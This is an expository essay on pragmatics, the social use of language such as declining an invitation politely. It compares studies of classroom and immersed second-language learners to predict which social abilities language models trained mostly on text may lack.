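# What language models can and cannot learn about social conduct from text

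## What social conduct consists of, and how learners and models acquire it

Pragmatics is the study of how people use language to act and to convey meaning in a social setting. It covers acts such as requests, apologies, hints and refusals, in which a grammatical sentence can still cause offence. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of what they know about pragmatics from written text. People who learn a foreign language in a classroom face a similar restriction, and linguists have long compared them with people who learn a language while living among its speakers. The linguists' findings can be used to predict which social abilities a model trained on text will lack.

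For example, a senior colleague invites a new employee home for dinner on Friday. The new employee would rather not go and needs to decline without damaging the relationship.

### What it takes to say no

Pragmatic competence is the ability to understand and produce language that suits the situation and the people in it. Taguchi (2016), in *Contexts and pragmatics learning*, divides it into three parts: knowledge of linguistic forms and their functions, sociocultural knowledge, and the ability to use both in interaction. Turning down the dinner requires all three.

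The newcomer needs pragmalinguistic knowledge, here meaning knowledge of the wordings that can serve as a refusal in English. Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig (2010), in *I'm Sorry-Can I Think About It?*, list direct ones ("No, I can't") and a longer set of indirect ones: giving a reason, proposing an alternative, apologising, asking for time to think, or repeating part of the invitation as a question ("Monday?").

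Some of these wordings would suit a friend but not a senior colleague. "Why don't we go out for dinner next week?", from the same list, might sound presumptuous coming from a new employee. Sociopragmatic knowledge is knowing which acts and wordings are appropriate with whom, and when. The norms can be quite specific. According to CARLA's *American English Refusals*, a page for language teachers, Americans tend to decline any invitation by saying something like "Thank you" or "I'd love to go", then expressing regret, then giving an excuse. With friends they also tend to end with a "Thank you", which they leave out with people above or below them in status. These are only tendencies, and one of the page's sample refusals to a boss has an apology but no thanks or excuse.

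Suppose the newcomer gives the excuse that a sister is visiting that weekend, and the colleague says to bring her along. The excuse no longer works, and the newcomer has a second or so to find another, accept, or admit to not wanting to come. Interactional competence is the ability to carry out social acts jointly with others over several turns, adjusting to their responses. Taguchi adds it to the two older kinds of knowledge. This addition changes where the competence lies. Barron (2020), in *Developing pragmatic competence in a study abroad context*, notes that researchers used to treat pragmatic competence as something inside the learner and ignored how learners negotiate an act with somebody else.

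A real refusal shows the difference. For *Eliciting Refusals* (2003), Morrison and Holmes recorded conversations in New Zealand in which Anthea Morrison invited friends to run a half-marathon with her. One friend asks whether she can do a walking one. The question is a joke and a mild no, but Morrison answers it seriously, saying there is one in Auckland. The friend asks when, hears the date, and asks whether Morrison is going. The friend laughs and says no only after Morrison asks her the same question.

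### Acts, hints and face

The invitation and the refusal are both speech acts, things people do by speaking rather than descriptions of the world. A refusal is also a responding act, and Felix-Brasdefer and Bardovi-Harlig point out that this makes it hard to avoid, because people interpret almost any reply in light of what came before. If the newcomer changes the subject, the colleague will probably take this as the start of a refusal.

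"My sister is visiting this weekend" contains no refusal at all. The colleague has to infer it, which makes it an implicature, the term Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduced for what a speaker conveys without saying it. Grice starts from a Cooperative Principle: people normally make their contributions fit the purpose of the exchange. Under it come four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
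- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or have no good evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The colleague then reasons roughly as follows. A remark about a sister looks irrelevant to a question about dinner, but the newcomer is presumably cooperating, so the remark must have something to do with Friday. It would if the visit took up the evening. So the newcomer is not coming, and expects the colleague to work that out.

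If there is no sister, the newcomer has quietly violated the maxim of Quality. Grice distinguishes this from flouting a maxim, where the speaker breaks it so openly that the hearer looks for a further meaning. Grice also mentions "Be polite", but he treats it as a different sort of maxim, outside the four groups. Much of the difficulty of declining dinner lies in being polite.

The best-known theory of that part, by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, is based on face, the public self-image that people try to protect for themselves and others in conversation. They took the term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and eLanguages' *social interaction and face* compares it to the everyday phrases "save face" and "lose face". Chen's *Chinese Politeness* quotes their definitions of two kinds of face. Negative face is a person's want for their actions to be "unimpeded by others", and positive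 face is the want for their wants to be desirable to at least some other people. The dinner invitation slightly threatens the newcomer's negative face because it asks for their Friday evening. A refusal threatens the colleague's positive face because it may suggest that the newcomer does not care for the company.

Positive politeness repairs this by showing liking and interest ("I've heard so much about your cooking"). Negative politeness avoids imposing, by apologising, hedging or showing deference ("I'm so sorry, I don't think I'll be able to"). Power affects which kind people choose, and HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) lists it as one of the three main factors in Brown and Levinson's account.

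Conversation analysts, who study recordings of ordinary talk, find that acceptances come quickly and plainly, while refusals tend to come late and with padding. In one recording that Chen reproduces, someone invited over for coffee replies, "Well that's awfully sweet of you. I don't think I can make it", and gives as reasons a newspaper advertisement and having to stay near the phone. Chen argues that speakers take trouble over refusals because refusals threaten face.

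Brown and Levinson meant their theory to be universal, and it drew heavy criticism over the following two decades. Chen's earlier research found that their theory explains how speakers of American English respond to compliments, but that a rival theory's maxim of modesty explains how Chinese speakers do. Face and politeness are still useful names for what is at stake on Friday, but groups weigh these considerations differently, and the newcomer has to learn how this group weighs them.

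### What people say they would say

Researchers often test these abilities with a discourse completion task, which describes a situation and asks participants what they would say. The dinner invitation would be a typical item. The method is cheap, works with large groups, and lets researchers vary the inviter's status while keeping everything else the same.

Its weakness is that it collects people's predictions about themselves. Morrison and Holmes tested how well these predictions match behaviour by comparing how the same six women refused in natural conversation, in role play and on paper, at least a week apart. They counted speaking turns and strategies, which are separate moves such as an excuse or an expression of regret.

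| | Turns to refuse an invitation | Strategies to refuse an invitation | Strategies to refuse food or drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural conversation | 2.7 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Role play | 3 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Written task | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The number of turns in the written task isn't informative, because the form has room for only one. The last column shows that the women used more words on paper than in real life to turn down a drink, and far fewer to turn down an invitation, so the two kinds of refusal no longer differed in length. Six friends are a very small sample, and all of them did the written task last. The researchers had also planned to include an invitation for a fixed time, like the Friday dinner, but after a pilot they judged it too likely to damage Morrison's friendships.

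Turnbull (2001), in *An appraisal of pragmatic elicitation techniques*, tested the hypothesis that people take more care over face when they refuse somebody of high status. Role plays and a staged but realistic request supported the hypothesis, but spoken and written discourse completion tasks did not. A written test may therefore miss the sensitivity to rank needed to respond to the dinner invitation.

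Morrison and Holmes conclude that discourse completion tasks can show what people know about norms and stock phrases, but cannot show how they refuse face to face. A common test of language models, describing a situation in a prompt and reading the reply, amounts to the same task and has the same limit. A good reply is evidence of pragmalinguistic knowledge and some sociopragmatic knowledge, but hardly of interactional competence, because the test ends before anyone responds to the model.

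### Classroom learners and immersed learners

Classroom learners are taught a language in a place where people do not generally speak it, while immersed learners live among its speakers, with or without lessons. The two groups differ measurably. Barron also says that students who come from classrooms tend at first to see the language as a set of rules and principles to study, while people learning it in the community see it as something social. Students on a year abroad are a mixed case, since most have already had years of lessons.

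Taguchi lists four advantages of being abroad: learners can observe local norms, practise and get feedback, make choices that have real consequences, and meet a range of styles and situations. One of Taguchi's examples is Mandy, a student of Japanese who stayed with a family for a summer. Japanese has a polite form and a plain form, and classes stress the polite one. At first Mandy used the polite form even to say that the food tasted good, which made her sound as if she were reporting a fact. While cooking with her host mother, she repeated the mother's plain form, and later she began using it unprompted.

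However, teachers and students routinely persuade, disagree and give feedback in class, and Taguchi thinks the old view that pragmatics hardly develops there needs revising.

### The stages of a model's training

A language model acquires its knowledge in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, it learns to predict text from an enormous general collection. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the result as a base model, which writes fluently and has extensive knowledge but has not been fitted to any one job. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated.

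Pretraining text includes plenty about dinner invitations. Novels contain refusals and the hurt feelings that follow. People on forums ask how to get out of a boss's party, and strangers tell them what they did wrong. Linguists publish transcripts of conversations. These sources provide wordings for responding to invitations, opinions about when those wordings are suitable, and secondhand accounts of other people's reactions.

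Most talk is never written down, though, and written versions usually lose the pauses and tone of voice. Anthropic's web crawler also does not access pages that require a password or a sign-in, which excludes many private exchanges, although private datasets may contain some. A more basic gap is that the model faces no social consequences in pretraining, which measures success only by how well the model predicts the text. If a character in a story turns down dinner rudely, the correct prediction is the rude line. In Taguchi's terms, the model gets a great deal of observation and variety but no practice.

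Developers then begin to shape the model into an assistant, with no sharp boundary between this stage and the one before it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a "midtraining" step of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1.1 billion of them from synthetic instruction data. Supervised fine-tuning follows, in which the model still learns by copying text, now chosen examples of good replies such as tactful refusals. *Controllable AI* says this stage brings out and formats existing abilities more than it teaches new ones.

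In preference training, the model begins to learn from people's reactions to its own words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual procedure. People choose between replies, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and developers use the scores to train the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable. Formally, training looks for the parameters that maximise E[R(x)], the expected reward R over outputs x that the model itself generates. A variant called direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

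Models acquire some sociopragmatic knowledge from raters' feedback. If a user wants help declining the dinner, for example, raters may prefer the warmer of two drafts. But the raters aren't the ones being turned down, and they give scores without reasons. They also judge how an assistant should treat a user, and the norms of that relationship may be a poor guide to how a junior employee should treat a senior one.

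Interactive training, in which the model learns from exchanges with another party, would come closer to the immersed learner's situation. The model could practise replying to a colleague who says to bring the sister along, with a reward that depends on how the conversation ends. The value of the practice depends on the partner, because if a second language model plays the colleague, the colleague's reactions also come largely from text. Not every developer includes such a stage. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), which describes a small model, lists four stages after pretraining (fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning on reasoning, and agentic training), and none of them centres on a conversation partner.

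Agentic training rewards a model for completing tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a program. Developers now prepare models for it at length. In Nanbeige4.2-3B's fine-tuning, the agentic share of the training text rises from 5.7% in the first phase to 68.9% in the last, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a separate round of fine-tuning on tool use and long tasks before reinforcement learning begins. This training does involve consequences and adjustment. Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers keep the model's mistakes visible to it but do not train it to repeat them, so that it learns to recover. In software tasks, however, the response to a mistake is an error message or a failed test, not a social reaction such as a person going quiet after a rude remark.

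Current public models have gone through all or most of these stages, so "text-trained" describes the source of most of their social knowledge, not their whole training. The question is which of the newcomer's abilities a model with that background is likely to lack, and whether the later stages supply them.

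## How classroom learners and immersed learners differ

If classroom learners reliably fail at something that immersed learners can do, explanations and written examples may not be enough to teach it, and a model trained on text may also lack it. There is less reason to expect models to lack an ability that good classroom learners have. Linguists have compared how well the two groups notice an inappropriate remark, work out what somebody implies, and refuse, and the results differ by ability.

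### Noticing an inappropriate remark

Kathleen Bardovi-Harlig and Zoltán Dörnyei published the best-known comparison in 1998. They tested 543 learners of English, 173 studying in the United States and 370 in Hungary, according to Wyner's *Second Language Pragmatic Competence*. The learners watched 20 short video scenes in which two students deal with other people during a school day, and they judged the last remark in each scene. Bardovi-Harlig (2026) describes the test in *Replication in L2 pragmatics* (L2 is short for second language). Eight of the remarks were grammatical but inappropriate, eight were appropriate but ungrammatical, and four had nothing wrong with them. Each scene played twice, and the second time the learners marked whether the remark was acceptable and, if not, how bad it was. Their answer sheet gave only the remark, so they had to watch the scene to judge it.

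Takamiya's *Pragmatic and Grammatical Awareness in Learners of Japanese* includes a similar test. In one item, a friend suggests seeing a film together, and the reply is "No, I won't." The Japanese reply is grammatical but inappropriate, because it is a curt way to turn down a friend.

In the 1998 study, learners in the United States noticed more of the inappropriate remarks than of the grammatical mistakes, and judged them more serious. Learners in Hungary did the opposite. The teachers in each country ranked the two kinds of error as their students did. The split was wider among more proficient learners. Kasper reports in *Four perspectives on L2 pragmatic development* that the more proficient students in Hungary judged both kinds of error more harshly than the less proficient ones, but the difference was much larger for grammar. In the United States, the more proficient learners noticed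 more inappropriate remarks and fewer grammatical mistakes. Bardovi-Harlig and Dörnyei concluded that the setting was the deciding factor.

The comparison was open to doubt for two reasons. The learners in Hungary shared a first language, while those in the United States had many, so the groups differed in more than where they lived. The researchers also assumed that anyone who rejected an inappropriate remark did so because it was inappropriate, but a learner might have wrongly thought its grammar was incorrect.

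Two later studies repeated the video test and checked this assumption. In one, the researchers trained some learners to tell the two kinds of error apart and had them sort the remarks. In the other, the researcher interviewed learners about why they had marked each error. Both found that learners could tell inappropriate remarks from ungrammatical ones, which supports the test. However, the studies disagreed about the effect of setting.

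Niezgoda and Röver (2001) ask whether students who can produce flawless conditional clauses can also handle an everyday exchange such as ordering a hamburger. They tested 48 learners at a private language school in Hawaii and 124 students in the Czech Republic. The Czech students noticed more of the inappropriate remarks than the learners in Hawaii did, and judged them more serious. The learners in Hawaii still considered inappropriate remarks worse than grammatical mistakes, which matches part of the earlier result. But in both places the less proficient learners cared more about appropriateness and the more proficient ones cared more about grammar. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that learners in the two settings move in opposite directions as they improve.

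The Czech students were among the top 5% of the country's learners of English. *Pragmatics in Language Teaching* (2001), the book that contains the study, calls them "a highly select group" who had won places on a teacher-training programme. They were taught entirely in English for 14 to 20 hours a week. The learners in Hawaii had been in the United States for 4.7 months on average and had come, in Bardovi-Harlig's summary, "to learn English and enjoy the beaches". She takes this to mean that classroom learners with enough proficiency or motivation can match immersed learners who have little of either.

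The other replication used groups that were more alike. In *Pragmatic awareness in ESL and EFL contexts* (ESL is learning English among its speakers, and EFL is learning it elsewhere), Schauer (2006) tested 16 German students at a British university, 17 German students in Germany and 20 native speakers. The students in Germany noticed fewer inappropriate remarks than those in Britain, as in the 1998 study. When Schauer counted only the errors that learners could correctly explain in the interview, the scores fell but the pattern stayed the same.

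Schauer tested the group in Britain again nine months later. They noticed more errors of both kinds, nearly as many as the native speakers did. They rated inappropriate remarks as significantly more serious than before, but their ratings of grammatical mistakes hardly changed. Testing the same people twice gives better evidence for an effect of immersion than comparing two groups, although some of the gain could come from knowing more English.

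The students in Germany were also an unusual class. Wyner notes that they were training as interpreters and translators and had many more hours of teaching than usual, yet they did not repeat the Czech students' success. Intensive teaching therefore doesn't reliably make up for not living where the language is spoken. However, the study had only 33 learners, and Schauer changed the answer sheet to include the line before the one learners had to judge. Bardovi-Harlig points out that learners could then have judged the written exchange without watching the video, though she thinks it unlikely that students this advanced did so.

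The 1998 conclusion was too strong. Immersed learners usually pay more attention to appropriateness, but the Czech students learned to notice inappropriate remarks without living abroad. Their case matters for language models because it shows that teaching and study can be enough to develop this ability, at least in good students. But those students also had teachers and classmates to talk to, which a model in pretraining lacks.

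Takamiya's results suggest that the pattern may also depend on the language. She tested 49 learners of Japanese in the United States and 41 in Japan on 23 written situations. The learners in Japan found 73.5% of the errors of each kind, and those in the United States about 63%, so the learners in Japan noticed more errors but were not especially alert to inappropriate remarks. The learners in the United States also judged the errors they found to be more serious, including the inappropriate remarks (4.8 against 3.7). Takamiya's explanation is that Japanese ties word choice so closely to social rank that learners struggle with it wherever they are. However, the learners completed the test outside class, where they could have had help, and Takamiya had no common measure of their proficiency.

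### Understanding what somebody implies

"My sister is visiting this weekend" works as a refusal only if the hearer draws the right conclusion. Lawrence Bouton spent years testing whether foreign students at an American university could interpret such remarks. *Effects of Proficiency and Length of Residence on the Pragmatic Comprehension* (Yamanaka, 2003) recounts his tests. Bouton first asked people to explain each remark in their own words, but many of the explanations were so indirect that he could not tell what the writers had understood, and he had to discard much of the data.

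He then wrote a test of 33 multiple-choice questions. Some of its implicatures were understated criticisms and some were ironic. Others relied on the hearer assuming that things happened in the order the speaker mentioned them. Still others were retorts such as "Is the pope Catholic?", which means that the answer is obviously yes.

Bouton gave the test to 28 Americans and to hundreds of newly arrived students from eight language and cultural groups. The new arrivals' results are the closest this series has to results for classroom learners. They interpreted the implicatures significantly differently from the Americans. The groups also differed from each other in how often they missed the American interpretation and in what they understood instead.

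Four and a half years later, Bouton retested 30 of the original participants who were still on campus. The gap between them and the Americans had shrunk a great deal but was still statistically significant. Irony was the only kind of implicature they still found difficult.

He also tested 34 students after 17 months in the country and again after 33 months. Indiana University's *Implicature* gives their mean scores as 18.06 and 18.80, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come in the first 17 months, although these scores don't show when in that period. Bouton (1994), in *Conversational implicature in a second language*, concludes that students learn this skill slowly without guidance and argues that English courses should teach it systematically.

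According to Bouton, some implicatures are easier to teach than others because they require different kinds of reasoning. The pope retort seems to be one of the easier ones because, unlike irony, it follows a fixed formula. The speaker answers a question with another whose answer is absurdly obvious, and a teacher can explain this in a sentence.

Later work confirms that irony is hard. Taguchi and two colleagues showed English-speaking learners of Spanish short filmed conversations containing 12 indirect refusals, 12 indirect opinions and 12 ironic remarks. Irony was the hardest to understand, as the researchers had expected. Refusals and opinions were equally easy, although the researchers had expected refusals to be easier because they follow more familiar conventions. Knight and Edmonds got the same result in 2024 with English-speaking learners of French, after rebuilding the whole test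 for French audiences.

Bouton's studies are weaker evidence about immersion than they first seem. Yamanaka points out that Bouton reported neither the participants' ages nor whether they had spent time in an English-speaking country before. Students who are still at a university after four and a half years may also differ from those who have left. However, scores on the implicature test had little to do with scores on general proficiency tests, which counts against the idea that the students had simply learned more English.

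Yamanaka also objects that the test was written and had no time limit, while a person in conversation has to understand at once. Taguchi (2008), in *The Role of Learning Environment in the Development of Pragmatic Comprehension*, measured speed as well as accuracy. She compared 60 Japanese students at a college in Japan with 57 learners of English at a college in the United States. Both groups took a listening test before and after 120 to 130 hours of classes. It contained 24 indirect refusals and 24 indirect opinions, such as a speaker implying that a film was bad by saying they were glad when it ended.

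Both groups became significantly faster and more accurate. The group in Japan improved much less in speed than in accuracy, while the group in the United States became considerably faster but only marginally more accurate. Wyner adds that the students in Japan gained more accuracy than the others on indirect refusals, but not on indirect opinions. This may be because Japanese and English speakers both refuse invitations by giving a reason, so the students could rely on what they already knew. The two languages have less in common in how they express indirect opinions.

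The study shows that people can learn to understand common implicatures without living among speakers, if they get enough teaching and practice. It can't show what ordinary lessons achieve, because the students in Japan had chosen a programme taught in English. They were probably keen, and they certainly heard far more English than most people who learn it at school. Three of them had also spent 9 to 11 months in an English-speaking country.

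Speed probably reflects how automatic understanding has become. Holtgraves, whose experiments Bardovi-Harlig describes, had native speakers of English read or hear short conversations that ended with a speech act. After "I appreciate your help so much. I couldn't have done it without you", they had to say whether the word "thank" had appeared. The correct answer was no, but they were slower to give it, and more often wrong, than after a similarly worded sentence that didn't thank anyone. They had apparently classified the remark as thanks without being asked. In a small study, Holtgraves found that second-language learners could identify speech acts but did not do so automatically while processing the conversation.

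For the new employee invited to dinner, slow understanding is itself a social problem, because a long pause already suggests a refusal. Faster understanding was the main benefit Taguchi's students got from being in the United States, but it has no clear equivalent for a model, whose response time depends mostly on its size and hardware. Accuracy does have an equivalent, and the students in Japan improved more on it.

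### Refusing politely

Understanding a refusal is easier than producing one. When learners produce one, they bring habits from their first language, which linguists call pragmatic transfer. Kasper gives examples from advanced learners of English who expressed thanks by translating phrases from their own language, such as "May God increase your bounty". The grammar is excellent, but few English speakers would thank someone that way.

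In 1987, Takahashi and Beebe used a discourse completion task to compare how Japanese learners of English in Japan and in the United States wrote refusals to requests, invitations, offers and suggestions from people of different status. Both groups carried Japanese habits into English, and the learners in Japan did so more, even though their English was better on average. Takahashi and Beebe suggested that good grammar gives learners "the rope to hang themselves", since it lets them express first-language sentiments more fully.

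Wyner offers two explanations for the difference, which the study can't separate. Learners in Japan had fewer chances to hear real English refusals, so they may have used Japanese ones instead. Alternatively, the learners in the United States may have been too weak in English to manage complicated indirect phrases, and so sounded more American simply because they were more direct.

First-language habits do not always make learners more indirect. Yamanaka cites Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz's 1990 study of refusals, along with several studies of other speech acts, in which Japanese learners of English were too direct by American standards. This contradicts the stereotype of Japanese speakers as extremely polite and vague. One possible reason is that Japanese speakers are often quite blunt with people of equal status, and many written tests give little information about who the other person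 is.

Learners may also have wrong ideas about the culture they are joining. Kasper describes a Japanese learner of English who thought aloud while preparing to refuse a friend's request for help moving house. The learner considered saying "I would like", rejected it as too polite for friends, and chose "I want". She knew both forms and which was more polite, so her pragmalinguistic knowledge was sound. Her mistake was sociopragmatic, because she wrongly believed that Americans would find the polite form excessive between friends.

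Being abroad does not guarantee good judgement either. In another of Kasper's examples, an adviser at an American university wants a foreign graduate student to take a particular course. The student seems reluctant but, instead of saying so, asks whether the course is required, what time it meets, who teaches it and whether there is a paper to write. The adviser takes the questions literally, answers each one and says the course won't be terribly difficult. In Kasper's view, the student knew that questions can convey reluctance but misjudged whether they would work here. Native speakers run this risk too, as Morrison's half-marathon invitation showed.

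Some mistakes come from teaching. Wyner describes a 2009 study in which Shimizu compared how learners of Japanese in Japan and abroad responded to compliments. The learners abroad relied heavily on denying the compliment. American speakers did not respond that way in English, so the habit did not come from their first language. These learners' textbooks recommended rejecting compliments above all other responses, presumably to teach Japanese modesty. Learners in Japan had read similar advice, but they also used the evasive replies that native speakers prefer, probably because they had heard them.

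A textbook can also go out of date. In 1993 Chen found that 95.7% of responses to compliments at a university in the Chinese city of Xi'an were rejections. Chen and Yang repeated the written test there 17 years later, and Bardovi-Harlig reports that 62.6% of the responses were acceptances. Students who had learned the older norm from a book would have been wrong about most of their contemporaries. Models have a similar problem because their training text mixes the norms of different decades, although it also contains real conversations alongside textbook advice, and those conversations could correct the kind of error Shimizu found.

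The evidence on time abroad is mostly encouraging but modest. In 2001 Yamagashira studied refusals by nine Japanese learners in the United States and found that those who had been there longer sounded more American. In a study published in 2003, Barron followed 33 Irish students of German through ten months in Germany. Many came to use more of the routine phrases that Germans use, though they rarely matched native speakers. Wyner explains that some didn't want to change their way of speaking because they regarded it as part of their personality. Learners therefore sometimes choose not to sound like native speakers, and a test score doesn't distinguish that choice from ignorance.

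Written tests may also force people to refuse when they otherwise would not. Yamanaka describes a study by Nelson and colleagues in which Egyptian participants had to say how they would refuse in a series of situations. Some said afterwards that in certain situations where the two people differed in status, they would not have felt able to refuse in real life. A learner who politely turns down a superior on paper may know how to phrase a refusal without understanding that refusing is unacceptable in that situation.

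### Delaying and softening a refusal

Role plays come closer to conversation because the other person responds. In *Proficiency and Preference Organization in Second Language Mandarin Chinese Refusals*, Wu and Roever had 28 learners of Chinese and 10 native speakers act out refusals of an invitation, a request and an offer, and examined whether the participants delayed and softened their refusals, as speakers usually do in ordinary talk.

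The 11 weakest learners began with a negative answer or used a single softener, such as an apology or a pause. The nine in the middle group mostly delayed their refusals and never gave a plain no. The eight advanced learners combined several ways of delaying and softening, and clearly adjusted their refusals to the situation. Native speakers used an even wider range of these methods and responded more systematically to what the other person had said.

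All of the learners had lived in China for about five to seven months, so the differences between them reflect proficiency more than setting. Several months among Chinese speakers had not been enough to teach the weakest group to delay saying no. These learners may have lacked the vocabulary, since someone who has to search for words can hardly produce an appreciative opening, a hesitation and a convincing excuse in the right order.

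Wu and Roever describe similar results for English from a 2018 study by Al-Gahtani and Roever. Learners with little English often refused requests with an explicit "no". More advanced learners began with "oh", agreed before objecting ("yes, but"), or gave only a reason and left the refusal unsaid. Yet none of them opened with "well", which native speakers often did. Although "well" is among the first words English learners meet, knowing it evidently did not teach them to use it to warn that bad news is coming.

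Neither study compares classroom learners with immersed ones, and role plays have no real consequences. Still, the studies show that a learner can know how to refuse but still fail to spread the refusal over several turns. They also give reason to be careful about using native speakers as a standard, since raters in Roever and Dai's (2021) study of Chinese role plays judged some native speakers less successful than some learners.

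However, a learner's conversational skill can grow without much improvement in grammar. Kasper recalls a learner known as Wes, whom Schmidt observed for three years. Wes's grammar hardly improved, but his pragmatic ability and his handling of conversation improved greatly. He is the opposite of the student who forms flawless conditional clauses but can't order a hamburger. A single case cannot show how common this is. A language model, unlike Wes, starts with near-perfect grammar, so the lack of words that held back Wu and Roever's weakest learners cannot explain its failures.

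### Saying too much

Unlike the blunt refusers, some learners say too much. Blum-Kulka and Olshtain (1986) and Edmondson and House (1991) studied these learners. This tendency is hard to measure because the length of an answer depends heavily on the question.

Bardovi-Harlig describes an experiment from 2000 in which Billmyer and Varghese asked people what they would say to borrow a classmate's notes. The short version of the scenario included little more than the fact that the participant had missed a class. The long version named the classmate, Tom, and explained how well the two knew each other, that an exam was two weeks away, and that Tom had been reluctant to lend his notes the last time. Native speakers and learners both gave longer, more personal answers to the long version. One learner answered the short version with "Hi. I missed class. Would you mind if I handed your notes?" A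 learner who read the long version addressed Tom by name, admitted that this was the third request, gave a reason for missing class, and offered to lend notes in return.

The longer answer is surely better in that situation. Length alone therefore can't show that a learner has misjudged what is appropriate, so researchers need native speakers' answers to the same prompt for comparison. The medium also affects how even native speakers answer, as Morrison and Holmes showed by comparing written and spoken refusals.

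What a learner adds to a refusal also matters. Wu and Roever cite two studies of Chinese refusals in which native speakers gave more specific and convincing reasons than learners did. One believable excuse may work better than three vague ones. The same cautions apply to models, since a long, apologetic refusal from a chatbot could reflect either poor social judgement or a detailed prompt.

The table below sets out the results by ability. The last column rates the evidence that the setting itself makes a difference.

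| Ability | Classroom result | Immersion result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing inappropriate remarks | Usually weaker, but the elite Czech group beat learners in Hawaii | Usually stronger; improved over nine months in Britain | Moderate: several direct comparisons, with conflicting results |
| Understanding indirect refusals and opinions accurately | Clear gains in Japan | Marginal gains in the United States | Limited: one comparison, with an unusual classroom group |
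| Understanding them quickly | Smaller gains | Large gains | Limited: the same comparison |
| Understanding irony | No separate classroom result | Still hard after four and a half years | Good that irony is hard; none on setting |
| Wording a refusal | More first-language habits, despite better English | Fewer such habits, but native norms remain distant | Weak: written tests and groups of unequal proficiency |
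| Responding to compliments | Overuse of the textbook's advice | Closer to native speakers | Limited: one comparison |
| Delaying and softening a refusal over several turns | No direct comparison | Weak learners still blunt after five to seven months | Weak on setting; better on proficiency |
| Keeping to a suitable length | No direct comparison | No direct comparison | Weak: length depends heavily on the prompt |

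## Which part of living among speakers does the teaching

Taguchi lists four advantages of living abroad, and text can supply two of them, observation of local norms and a variety of styles and situations. It can't supply practice with feedback or real consequences for the reader's choices, because nobody in a novel reacts to the reader. If immersed learners do better mainly because they see and hear more of the language, a model trained on enough text might do as well. But more text won't help much if they do better because people respond to what they say.

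Comparisons between classroom and immersed learners can't show which part of living among speakers helps people learn. Taguchi calls them "black box" studies because they record where learners lived but not what they did there. A student who lives abroad but spends every evening with friends from home still counts as immersed. Other researchers have therefore asked learners how they spend their time, or recorded their conversations.

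### Time abroad and contact with speakers

If exposure to a language alone taught people its pragmatics, those who had been abroad longer should know more. *Proficiency, length of stay, and intensity of interaction* (Bardovi-Harlig and Bastos, 2011) tested this with 122 learners of English in the United States. It focused on conventional expressions, the set phrases that speakers regularly use for a social task, such as "I'm just looking" to a shop assistant. The learners listened to 60 phrases, some genuine and some altered ("Nice to introduce you"), and marked how often they heard each one. They also responded aloud to 32 situations.

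Intensity of interaction predicted both how well learners recognised the phrases and how often they produced them, while length of stay predicted neither. Proficiency also predicted production.

However, "intensity of interaction" combined the time learners spent using English with native speakers, using it with other learners, and watching television. *Second Language Learners' Recognition and Production of Conventional Expressions* (DeBoer, 2015) reports that the researchers suspected conversation accounted for most of the effect, but a combined score can't show this. The participants had also been in the country for only one to eight months, so length of stay had little chance to make a difference.

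DeBoer repeated the study with 50 learners whose stays ranged from 1 to 42 months. Length of stay still had no effect. Intensity had a weaker effect than before. It significantly predicted the phrases learners used to start an exchange, such as a warning to a friend about a puddle, but not their replies or their recognition of phrases. Proficiency predicted both recognition and production.

In one of DeBoer's situations, a host says "Thanks for coming" at the end of a party. Most native speakers thanked the host in return. Only 4% of them said "You're welcome", compared with 56% of the learners. Those learners knew a polite reply to thanks, but not that a guest is expected to thank the host.

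Two things likely explain the weaker effect of intensity. DeBoer added internet and social media use to the score, which may have diluted the effect of conversation. The learners' estimates were also unreliable. One reported 90 hours a week of conversation in English, and another 80 hours a week on social media.

Barron reviews a study of exchange students in Australia that gives better evidence that time alone isn't what matters. Grieve compared teenagers on five-month and ten-month exchanges, testing both groups after five months. Those on the shorter exchange used fewer of the expressions typical of Australian teenagers. Grieve also found that they were less motivated and had put less effort into making friends. They may have seen little point in making friends when they were about to leave.

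The company learners keep also seems to matter. Magliacane and Howard followed two groups of Italians in Ireland, university students and au pairs, for six months and recorded how they used the word "like" in conversation. Both groups came to use it more, but the au pairs' use was closer to that of native speakers. The researchers attribute this to students from abroad often sharing lessons and flats with other foreigners. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since people who choose to live with a family may be keener to talk.

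### Talking and watching

Watching television involves observation and variety, but no feedback. A fair test would therefore compare learners who mostly talk to people with learners who mostly watch and read. Taguchi, Xiao and Li (2016) came close to this in *Effects of Intercultural Competence and Social Contact on Speech Act Production*. They followed 109 American students of Chinese through a semester in Beijing and asked how many hours a week they spent on interactive activities, such as talking with Chinese friends, and on non-interactive ones, such as watching Chinese television.

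In *Learning Contexts & L2 Pragmatic Development* (Li, 2020), the students took a 24-item spoken discourse completion task at the start and end of the semester, which included requests, refusals and responses to compliments. Their average score rose from 93.5 to 107.7, a large gain. Average interactive contact rose from 9.7 to 14.6, while non-interactive contact rose only from 5.7 to 6.7, a change that could be due to chance.

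The statistical model combined both kinds of contact into a single factor, so it gives no separate effect for either and can't show that conversation caused the improvement. Taguchi wrote before the study was published that the two kinds had different effects, but this model can't confirm that. Conversation and test scores both rose over the semester, but so did many other things, including the number of Chinese lessons the students had taken.

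In the model, social contact as a whole was related to improvement. The researchers also measured how easily students adapt to other cultures, using questions about things like openness and coping with stress. Contact and adaptability together explained 26% of the differences in how much students improved. Adaptability had no significant direct effect and helped only because adaptable students had more contact.

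Other studies have similar problems. DeBoer describes one in which Matsumura followed 137 Japanese students through eight months in Canada and tested how they would give advice in 12 situations. Exposure to English predicted their scores, while proficiency mattered only indirectly, because students with better English sought more exposure. But Matsumura's measure of exposure combined conversation with classes, emails, films and television.

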